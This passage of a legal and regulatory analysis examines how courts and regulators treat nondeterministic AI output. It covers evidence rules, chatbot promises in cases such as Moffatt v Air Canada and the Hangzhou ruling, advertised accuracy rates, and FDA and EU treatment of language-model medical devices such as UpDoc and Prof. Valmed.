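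The presumption fits generative AI badly, because a chatbot can work as designed and still produce a false statement. A defendant who repeats the prompt and gets a different answer hasn't shown a malfunction, since the system normally varies its answers. If courts applied the presumption to a chatbot's output, it would be hard to rebut but would do little to establish whether the output was true.

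In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice began reviewing the presumption by publishing *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a request for evidence that did not itself change the law. The ministry warned that making prosecutors prove that every computer worked could slow down cases. It stopped taking responses that April, and the Starmer government, which had launched the review, ended in 2026.

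It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not data that a device merely records. A chatbot log would count as recorded data when a party uses it to prove what the chatbot wrote, but the chatbot's answer would count as generated evidence when a party uses it to prove that the answer is true.

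## Chatbot promises and accuracy claims under contract and consumer law

An AI system can cost people money without injuring anyone. A traveller may buy a ticket because a chatbot misdescribes the refund rules, or a hospital may buy software because of an advertised error rate. Courts must decide whether a company has to honour what its chatbot wrote, and regulators must decide what evidence a company needs before advertising how often its system is right.

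### The programmer's state of mind

Contract law sometimes releases a person from a mistaken bargain if the other side knew about the mistake. The leading case on applying this rule to contracts made by programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software written almost entirely by one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen. For times when the exchange had few or no other offers, Boonen programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency.

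In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders, and the number of offers gradually fell. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price. In thirteen trades, the customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

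Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. Since nobody on either side knew about the trades as they happened, the majority looked at what Boonen knew between writing the program and the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect his company if something unexpected happened, so the contracts stood. The majority also rejected much of Quoine's argument because the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

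The court looked to the programmer because B2C2's software was deterministic. It would "do just what it was programmed to do", so the judges could trace the price back to the person who had chosen it and consider that person's reasons.

That reasoning doesn't work for a language model. Suppose an airline's chatbot, built on another company's foundation model, offers a €900 ticket for €9. The developer trained the model, the airline wrote the chatbot's instructions, and sampling produced the digits. A court that questioned everyone involved might learn why the chatbot can make such offers, but it wouldn't find anyone who intended or foresaw this one.

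The majority also relied on the traders' willingness to accept whatever the programs did within their "programmed parameters". A chatbot that can write any sentence has few such limits, unless the airline adds a fixed rule that every price must come from a database.

The majority stated its rule only for deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of their own". Part of the reasoning could still apply to AI systems, because the court did not require a programmer to foresee the exact mistake and it counted knowledge gained while the program was running. A trading firm could therefore have the relevant knowledge if it learns that its AI agent often profits from other people's typing errors and leaves the agent running.

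If a person accepts the €9 offer, a court can ask what that person knew. The case is harder when the side that benefits from the mistake also uses a nondeterministic system and no human is watching. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose mental state counts in that case.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, proposed a test that avoids this problem. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 itself sent an email the next morning headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The test suits nondeterministic systems because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the output. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human check that the parties had chosen to do without. The test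 also helps only with glaring errors, since a reasonable person would notice a ticket at 1% of its usual price but not a refund deadline that was wrong by a month.

### Rules for unexpected outputs

The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL (2024), has drafted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can enact, covering both deterministic and nondeterministic systems. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this attribution. Under this rule, the airline could not argue that the €9 offer was the chatbot's rather than its own.

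The airline might still not have to sell the ticket for €9. Under an optional article, the customer cannot rely on the offer if the airline could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the airline did not expect it. The €9 offer probably meets both conditions. A plausible but wrong refund deadline does not meet the second condition, because the customer has no reason to suspect an error.

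The first condition is harder to apply when a company has measured its failure rate. The airline then expects some wrong quotes but doesn't know which quotes will be wrong. UNCITRAL's *Guide to Enactment* tells courts to consider what the party could reasonably have expected of the particular action, which favours the airline. But the guide also starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its system's output.

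The drafters considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it. They decided to leave this to judges, so courts in a country that enacts the model law will still have to answer the question that *Quoine* left open.

English lawyers have concentrated on negligence. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement prepared by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the draft defined AI as technology that is autonomous, a term meant to capture an unpredictable relationship between input and output. The statement does not bind courts, though they have often cited the taskforce's earlier work. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that the statement does not cover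 how AI systems form contracts.

Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that, for false statements, the taskforce suggests courts look for carelessness in an AI system's design, testing and deployment rather than in its output. Courts would then examine decisions that people made and can explain, instead of one unpredictable sentence. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* adds that a company would be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously unless acts "of the kind in question" were unforeseeable. A company that had measured the rate of a kind of error could hardly argue that such errors were unforeseeable.

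The taskforce also says that a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as made by or for the business, but that someone who merely passes on text as AI-generated, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. This distinction helps explain why courts in Canada and China reached opposite results.

### The airline that had to pay

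In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot suggested that he could claim the reduction after travelling. It also linked to an Air Canada web page that contradicted this advice. Moffatt flew to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline later refused him the reduction.

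In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Because the tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, it did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding contractual promise.

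Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2024) and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case gives little guidance on how much care a nondeterministic one requires. Evidence of thorough testing might have given the airline a better defence.

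In a German case that did not address the question of care, a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot told people that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The clinic's website had never said this, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. Someone who checked only the website's fixed pages would have missed the false claim.

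In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated answers from a clinic's chatbot as the clinic's own misleading commercial acts (MME, 2026). Under German law, a court can order a business to stop such acts without finding it at fault. The clinic had already shut the chatbot down, but the court still issued an order because the clinic had not formally undertaken to stop.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) considers the ruling consistent with *Moffatt*. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. If it stands, a clinic that keeps using a nondeterministic chatbot will need a reliable filter for such claims, since telling the model not to repeat them may only make them rarer.

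### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025, a user named Liang asked a Chinese company's general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus inaccurately. When Liang corrected it, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's own admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

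The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The court announced the result on December 29, 2025, but had not published the full judgment by February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) carries a detailed account from the *People's Court Daily*, the newspaper of China's Supreme People's Court.

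On the promise, the court held that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot make its own commitments or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to state or convey an intention to pay, and had never indicated that it would be bound by the chatbot's output. The court also found that social custom and business practice gave Liang no reasonable basis for relying on a "randomly generated" promise.

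The UNCITRAL model law would probably lead to the same result for different reasons. The company did not use its chatbot to make contracts about compensation, so a court might not attribute the promise to the company. If a court did, the optional article on unexpected actions would probably stop Liang from relying on the promise, because he should have realised that the company did not expect its chatbot to offer him money.

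The court classified the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to show that the company had been careless. It gave several reasons, including that such a chatbot has no specific purpose or workable standard for quality inspection, and that its provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control its output. A senior judge of the court added in a commentary that no output can be fully reproduced.

A tester can measure a failure rate without reproducing any particular answer, which weakens the argument about inspection. The court's own standard of care seems to depend on such measurements. According to CTILS, the standard generally requires providers to use industry-standard methods so that reliability reaches the market average, and checking this requires measuring how often different systems fail.

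The court said a provider must strictly screen out illegal and harmful content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and take the industry's usual steps to improve accuracy. The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It had also used retrieval, which supplies the model with relevant documents before it answers. The court concluded that the company was not at fault.

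Liang also failed to prove any loss. He said that because of the error he had missed the chance to apply and had to spend money checking the facts, but he offered no evidence. The court found that the error had not materially affected his decision.

Moffatt, by contrast, had bought a ticket, and the chatbot he used answered on Air Canada's behalf about the airline's own fares. Air Canada knew its refund policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it, whereas a general chatbot's provider cannot check every fact about every university. An airline whose customer-service chatbot made the promise Liang received would have a weaker case than the Chinese company did, because customers expect such a service to represent the airline.

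But running a general-purpose service doesn't always protect a company. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich held a search engine's operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content, not as search results. Unlike Liang, the companies could be harmed by false statements they didn't believe, because the statements were about them.

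### One severe error in 100,000

Companies also make claims about their systems in advertisements. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, in breach of the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

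The settlement, called an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, lasts five years and imposes no fine. Pieces must define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain the calculation. It must not mislead customers about the accuracy or testing of its products, and must tell them about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses.

Pieces denied breaking the law and maintained that it had represented its error rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement. The settlement did not establish the true error rate, so it does not show that the advertised figure was false.

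The company reported that it had produced 5.4 million summaries. Its advertised rate of less than 1 in 100,000 implied that fewer than 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. The following table uses the zero-failure calculation to show what doctors could have concluded, with 95% confidence, if they had checked a random sample of the summaries and found no severe hallucinations.

| Summaries checked | Upper limit on the severe error rate | Severe errors this would allow in 5.4 million |
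|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 in 100,000 | 3,240 |
| 50,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 324 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 54 |

Finding no severe errors in 5,000 summaries would be consistent with a rate 60 times the advertised one. If doctors had checked all 5.4 million summaries and found 53 severe errors, the claim would have been true of those summaries. But to show with 95% confidence that the underlying rate was below 1 in 100,000, they would have had to find no more than 41.

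The sample would also need to represent all the hospitals and kinds of patient the claim covered. Pieces would need to define "severe" before the check and set a rule on whether to count errors that staff corrected before using a summary. Complaints from hospitals would be poor evidence because staff report only the errors they notice.

The duty to explain the calculation would help a hospital judge such a figure. If Pieces disclosed that it had checked 5,000 summaries, a statistician could see that the sample was too small. But a hospital without statistical expertise might still accept the figure without question.

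### Who needs the evidence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss when half the texts are AI-written. According to the FTC, the company had trained or adjusted the underlying model to work well only on academic writing. Even if the 98% figure was right for academic text, customers could not expect the same accuracy on blog posts.

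The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence and notify customers about the order.

A small test can disprove a claim like Workado's, because a detector that is right 98% of the time would almost never get only 53 out of 100 texts right. The Pieces claim is much harder to disprove. Even if the true rate were ten times the advertised limit, a regulator who checked 30,000 summaries would expect only about three severe errors. Finding a single error would prove little, because a system with a true rate of one severe error per 100,000 summaries would still produce at least one in a sample of that size 26% of the time.

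A rule that required regulators to prove the true failure rate would favour the companies with the boldest claims. The Workado order avoids this by requiring the company to have evidence for its claims before it advertises them. Companies may object that this discourages them from publishing useful figures, but a company with a smaller sample can still publish a more modest figure that its evidence supports.

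Florida and eight other states sued OpenAI in 2026 over claims about ChatGPT's safety. "Safe" doesn't specify a failure rate, so a company can argue that the word expresses an opinion or a goal. The states' argument would be stronger if an advertisement implied something measurable, such as that safeguards keep working in long conversations, while the company's own tests showed that they often failed.

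Such a case would avoid some of the problems of proof in an injury suit. A state would not have to reproduce the reply that harmed a particular user, because the company's advertising claim is about the system as a whole. Test results, complaints and internal measurements from when the advertisement ran could show whether the company had a basis for that claim. The suits are still at an early stage.

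### What a general warning can cure

Chatbot companies often display a warning that their systems can make mistakes. This does little to correct a specific accuracy claim, because both statements can be true. A hospital that reads "fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000" already knows the software makes mistakes and wants to know how often. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the warning is true even though the advertised figure is a hundred times too low.

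The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception similarly says of advertising in general that accurate information in the text may not remedy a misleading headline. A warning deep in a contract is even less likely to remedy a misleading claim, although a hospital with lawyers and technical staff may find it harder than a consumer to argue that it was misled.

*Quoine* shows that a warning can also fail as a contract term. Quoine had said on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that this statement was not part of the contract, because it looked like a summary of risks and Quoine had not told users it was changing the terms. Even if the statement had been a term, it would not have covered trades in which both programs worked as intended. By the same reasoning, a warning that covers only malfunctions might not cover a wrong answer from a language model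 that is working normally.

In *Moffatt*, the correct information was one click away, but the tribunal did not accept that a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a clear exclusion of liability would have protected the airline.

The warnings in the Hangzhou case worked better because they concerned the chatbot's answers, and the company had not promised that those answers would be accurate. In the court's view, though, a general notice is not enough when important interests are at stake. The provider must also warn the user at the time, in a way that prevents misplaced trust.

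A general warning can reduce how far users may reasonably rely on a chatbot's answers, but it isn't evidence for a company's claim about how often those answers are wrong. To correct such a claim, the company has to qualify the figure it gives. For example, Pieces could say, if it were true, that doctors checked 300,000 randomly chosen summaries from named hospitals and found no severe errors, and define what it counted as severe.

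## Medical devices approved by keeping the decision rule fixed

Consumer law mostly deals with a company's claims after it has made them, but the makers of many medical devices must satisfy a regulator before they can sell them. In the US, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless it works chemically in the body, as a drug does. Software can meet this definition by itself. The intended use matters more than the code, so a program that does simple arithmetic becomes a device when a company sells it to calculate insulin doses.

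The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class II devices that need review reach the market by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can use a route called De Novo.

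Because this test is a comparison, the FDA can clear a device without a stated failure rate. This is a problem for a nondeterministic system unless its maker can separate the part that varies from the part that makes the medical decision.

### What validation has to show

Device makers must also validate their products by showing evidence that each product meets its users' needs and suits its intended use. Until February 2026, US rules required evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled", according to a copy of *21 C.F.R. § 820.3 Definitions*.

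On February 2, 2026, new rules replaced that definition. eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) adopts the definitions of validation in two international standards, ISO 13485 and ISO 9000, and has none of its own. The ISO 9000 definition, which Electropedia's *validation* (2024) reproduces, requires evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled" and omits the word "consistently", which the earlier definition included.

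This probably changes little in practice. The FDA explained in *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) that it had dropped its proposed definitions of process and design validation because the standards already covered them. ISO 13485 still requires makers to show that certain production processes "achieve planned results consistently", according to a copy of *7.5.6 Validation of processes for production and service provision*. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which now carries a note about the new rules, also keeps the phrase "consistently fulfilled".

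Neither definition requires identical outputs. A maker could require an app to record at least 999 of every 1,000 spoken glucose readings correctly, and a nondeterministic system could meet that requirement consistently. The FDA's Joseph Tartal writes in his training slides, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, that validation plans must document acceptance criteria and statistical techniques. The glucose app's requirement would need both.

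The 2002 guidance assumes that a maker can easily produce thousands of program copies that "function exactly the same as the original". It warns that testing alone is usually not enough and recommends a controlled development process with reviews at each stage. A company that builds a device on another company's foundation model cannot control how that model was developed, so it has to rely more on testing.

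### From a spoken reading to an insulin dose

On December 23, 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc (K253281), a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its predicate was d-Nav, an older system that also calculates a patient's next insulin dose. Both devices fall under the regulation for a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", a category that now includes drug-dose calculators.

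A clinician uses UpDoc's web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient can then type in a glucose reading, send it from a connected meter or say it aloud. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the cloud software consists of a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service and computes the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings.

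The FDA did not publish exactly how the device turns speech into a dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, reconstructs the likely process from the FDA's documents and the device maker's patents. In that reconstruction, the conversational part turns speech into structured facts, such as a glucose value and a list of symptoms. Software checks those facts and passes them to the clinical part, which applies the clinician's rule. The conversational part then tells the patient the result.

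In an invented example, a clinician's rule cuts the dose by 10% after any reading below 70 and raises it by 10% if the last three readings average more than 130. A patient who takes 20 units has had readings of 118 and 112 and now says "sixty-five". If the app records 65, the rule cuts the dose to 18 units, and the app can tell the patient to eat something sweet. The rule gives 18 units every time it receives those three numbers, however the conversation was worded.

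Neither of the FDA's documents mentions a language model, but UpDoc's announcement of June 25, 2026 describes the product as the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc (2026)). Innolitics cautioned the same day that the announcement might concern a newer device, but the law firms McGuireWoods and Steptoe both connect it to the December clearance. The public record doesn't identify the model, its version or its temperature setting, though the FDA may have seen these details in the confidential submission.

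### The evidence for UpDoc

The company's summary, which the FDA published with the clearance letter, lists voice and chat entry among the key differences from d-Nav, whose users type on a keypad. The FDA's own comparison table lists only the supported insulins as a difference. The two devices look very similar if speech is treated as just another way to enter a number. But a language model can record the wrong number when the patient has said the right one. People also mistype numbers, which is a reason to treat speech and typing alike, but a patient who mistypes can see the wrong digits on the screen.

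The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and its usability. FDA reviewers wrote that representative patients and clinicians could use the device without errors that might compromise safety, but did not report how many people took part or how many readings were entered. Those numbers matter because even if 60 patients each spoke one reading and the app recorded all of them correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

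The decision summary marks clinical studies "Not applicable", and the company's summary says that "No clinical testing was performed". Authorisation without a clinical study is fairly common. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, which found that 24% had no clinical performance study.

UpDoc's founders ran a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice system for adjusting insulin. According to DHInsights, patients who used it reached their best dose sooner and had better glucose control than patients who received standard care. The trial supports the general idea of adjusting insulin by voice. But it ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the models that UpDoc reportedly used in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how accurately the current product records speech.

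### Changes approved in advance

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests for each. UpDoc can make these changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. Such plans address a long-standing problem, which is that changes to released software can introduce defects. The 2002 guidance reported that 192 of the 242 software-related device recalls between 1992 and 1998 came from defects that makers introduced when they changed the software after release.

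UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change: default settings and clinical definitions, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data. After a change, the company must run automated tests and pass all of them. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", and data imported from another source must exactly match the values a patient would have entered by hand.

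Requiring a 100% pass rate makes sense for the dosing rule, because a test that passes once will pass every time until someone changes the software. A 100% pass rate is weaker evidence that the conversation is reliable. If the app misrecords 1 in 1,000 spoken readings, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without an error. If 10,000 patients each spoke one reading a day, that error rate would produce about ten wrong readings daily. A company could also rerun a failed test until it passed, unless the plan prohibited this.

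The public version of the plan doesn't list replacing the language model as a permitted change. The company must assess any change outside the plan and make a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But it may not know that an assessment is needed if the model's provider changes the model unannounced. The plan allows new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, in the interface and patient instructions. If UpDoc extended them to speech, it would need to measure the error rate in each one, because a model that records numbers well in English may do worse in another language.

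### What a fixed rule stops

The dosing rule prevents the most obvious danger, which is that the language model makes up a dose. It also limits sudden changes, because UpDoc caps each adjustment at 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise. But the rule can still give a wrong dose if the facts it receives are wrong, and it doesn't control what the patient hears afterwards.

If a patient says "sixty-five" and the app records 165, the last three readings average about 132, and the invented rule raises the dose to 22 units instead of cutting it to 18. The patient's blood glucose is already low, and more insulin would lower it further, but the app doesn't advise eating something sweet. The limit wouldn't catch the error, because both doses are within 20% of the original 20 units. A range check wouldn't catch it either, because 165 is a plausible reading.

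| Error | Does the fixed rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| The language model makes up a dose | Yes, if the app accepts doses only from the rule |
| The dose rises by half in one step | Yes, if the limit is 20% |
| The app records 65 as 1,650 | Yes, if the rule rejects impossible values |
| The app records 65 as 165 | No |
| The patient mentions feeling shaky and the app does not record it | No |
| The app gives the right dose but says to take it twice a day | No |
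| The clinician enters the wrong target | No, and the rule repeats the mistake every time |

The unrecorded symptom matters because symptoms trigger one of UpDoc's main safety features. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's protocol does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A patient who says "I was a bit shaky last night, but it's one eighteen this morning" mentions a symptom in passing, and the lock works only if the language model picks it out.

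Three other safeguards would each prevent some of these errors. The app could show the number on the screen and wait for the patient to confirm it, though patients who do this every morning may stop reading the number. It could also take readings directly from a meter, or display the dose and timing in fixed text that the language model cannot rewrite. The FDA's summary doesn't say whether UpDoc asks patients to confirm the number on screen or displays the dose and timing in fixed text.

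### A fixed core or a fixed envelope

Innolitics advises other companies to copy the general design, in which deterministic clinical logic sits behind a boundary that only structured data can cross, and the language model handles the conversation outside it. Innolitics thinks this narrow design probably explains why UpDoc could use a predicate device instead of the De Novo route.

A related proposal puts the language model inside the boundary. The model suggests an action, and fixed rules around the model, sometimes called a deterministic envelope, reject any action outside set limits. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl's proposal for regulated software development works similarly.

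With a fixed core, the patient in the example gets exactly 18 units as long as the app records the readings correctly. An envelope limits the size of an error but doesn't guarantee the correct dose. If the envelope allows changes of up to 20%, the language model could suggest anything from 16 to 24 units, and the software would accept 24 even though 18 was right.

An envelope can cover tasks for which nobody can write a complete rule, but it can enforce only limits that a program can check. Software can easily reject a dose above 24 units, but it can't reliably judge whether a paragraph about chest pain is too reassuring. If another language model makes that judgement, the envelope is no longer deterministic. Tighter limits also block more good answers, as the safeguard in the crisis example did.

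Both designs make testing easier, because engineers can check the fixed part thoroughly and concentrate repeated tests on the part that varies. With either design, they still need to measure how often the conversation fails. If a company's model makes the clinical judgement itself, the company needs evidence about that judgement. The FDA took up this issue in a 2026 discussion paper and advisory meetings.

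### When the model writes the medical answer

Europe has already certified a device of this kind. Prof. Valmed uses a language model to write answers to clinicians' questions about diagnosis and treatment. VDE, a technology organisation, helped develop it. VDE's press release *Medical co-pilot* (2025) says that a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices for the EU market, certified the product as class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four main risk classes.

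Prof. Valmed controls the model's sources instead of its conclusions. The system searches a closed database of 2.5 million medical documents, and GPT-4 combines the results into an answer. According to Hardian Health's *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, the manufacturer treated GPT-4 as "software of unknown provenance", a category for components whose development the device maker cannot fully document. Certification took 18 months. The manufacturer asked the system the same hundreds of questions several times to check its consistency, compared it with specialists, and then tested it with medical professionals from different backgrounds.

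The consultancy's account mentions about 900 questions and a "safety index" of 0.26, but the index is hard to interpret without the scale or the method. The full test results were not public in June 2025, when Kirschner, Epping and colleagues ran an independent test, reported in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (2026). They asked Prof. Valmed 130 neurology questions, four times each, and had two raters judge the answers against US guidelines.

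The raters found 76.2% of the answers correct, 14.6% inaccurate and 6.9% wrong. The system refused three questions, all about diagnosing brain death. The rating changed between repetitions for 17 of the 130 questions. The percentages use each question's most common rating, so a question that received three correct answers and one wrong one counts as correct, although a doctor who asks only once could get the wrong answer.

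Kirschner and colleagues found no meaningful problem with invented sources, which suggests that the closed database worked as intended. But the model could still draw a wrong conclusion from a genuine document, so, as with UpDoc's dosing rule, controlling one part of the system did not control the rest. The share of wrong answers is also uncertain because there were only 130 questions. If they were a random sample of what neurologists ask, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 13%.

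Certification did not make Prof. Valmed more accurate than its competitors. In the neurology comparison, it did better than eight of the 16 other systems or settings and worse than one, a reasoning model restricted to two neurology websites. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) compared the three systems on 60 case descriptions. Prof. Valmed's first suggestion matched the diagnosis in 23.3% of cases, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 35.0% for OpenEvidence, a free tool for clinicians. No difference between any two systems was statistically significant, and the researchers ran each case only once, so they did not measure consistency.

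Supporters of certification can reply that it requires the maker to manage risks, keep records and control changes, and was never meant to select the most accurate system. The refusals on brain death may result from these requirements. But Kirschner and colleagues suggest that the certification process may make it harder to adopt newer models, which could leave doctors with a well-documented system that is less accurate than an uncertified one.

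### Tools that nobody reviews before sale

Many clinicians already use uncertified tools. Kremer and colleagues expect them to keep turning to general-purpose models, which are easy to access, cost little and seem to perform well. US law also does not treat some software that advises clinicians as a medical device, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Cited sources can help a doctor do this, but they may not show why the model preferred one treatment, and a colleague who asks the same question may receive different advice.

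How consumer tools are regulated depends heavily on what their makers say they are for. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare can summarise a subscriber's medical history, explain test results and prepare questions for an appointment, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*. Explaining a glucose result is similar to what a reference book does, but telling the patient to change an insulin dose based on it would be much closer to what the FDA reviewed in UpDoc. A language model can go from one to the other in a single conversation.

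Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* calls UpDoc's clearance "narrow" and the gap around it "wide". UpDoc complains that "AI doctors" are reaching the market with "limited scrutiny", though it has a commercial interest in stricter rules for competitors. Requiring review of every chatbot that discusses health would be hard to justify, since people also get such information from books and websites. But a patient can give a general chatbot the same three glucose readings and ask how much insulin to take. If it answers with a number, the language model has determined the dose without a clinician's settings or the 20% limit.

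## The FDA's proposal to test generative devices as clinicians are tested

A company that keeps a language model out of the medical decision, as UpDoc did with its dosing rule, can test that decision like ordinary software. A device whose model gives the medical advice itself needs a different kind of test. In August 2026 the FDA suggested one based on how medicine tests doctors. Testers would examine a sample of the device's skills, confirm that it works in a clinical setting, and keep checking it after it goes on sale.

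### From the advisory meetings to the discussion paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on November 20 and 21, 2024, to discuss generative AI. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, members wanted the agency to sort devices by risk and find a measure of whether a model stays accurate over time, and they considered a central database of user-reported errors essential. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device lobby AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new approval pathways.

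A second meeting, in November 2025, covered mental health. Experts there wanted the FDA to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from prescription devices with clinical oversight, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

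The FDA starts from the view that methods developed for software "with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Testers normally run a representative sample of inputs, but a generative device may accept too wide a range of inputs for that. Medical boards face a similar problem, since they cannot test a doctor on every patient the doctor might meet.

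It is unclear whether the FDA thinks it has authorised a generative device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not, but UpDoc says its cleared product uses language models. One possible explanation is that the FDA does not count a device as generative when a fixed rule makes the medical decision.

### Placing a device on the risk grid

Suppose a company builds an app that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor within a few days or stay at home. The company would first place the app on a two-axis grid.

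One axis measures how independently a function acts. It runs from giving information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally to acting without supervision. The other axis measures how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. In the FDA's examples, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, and advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

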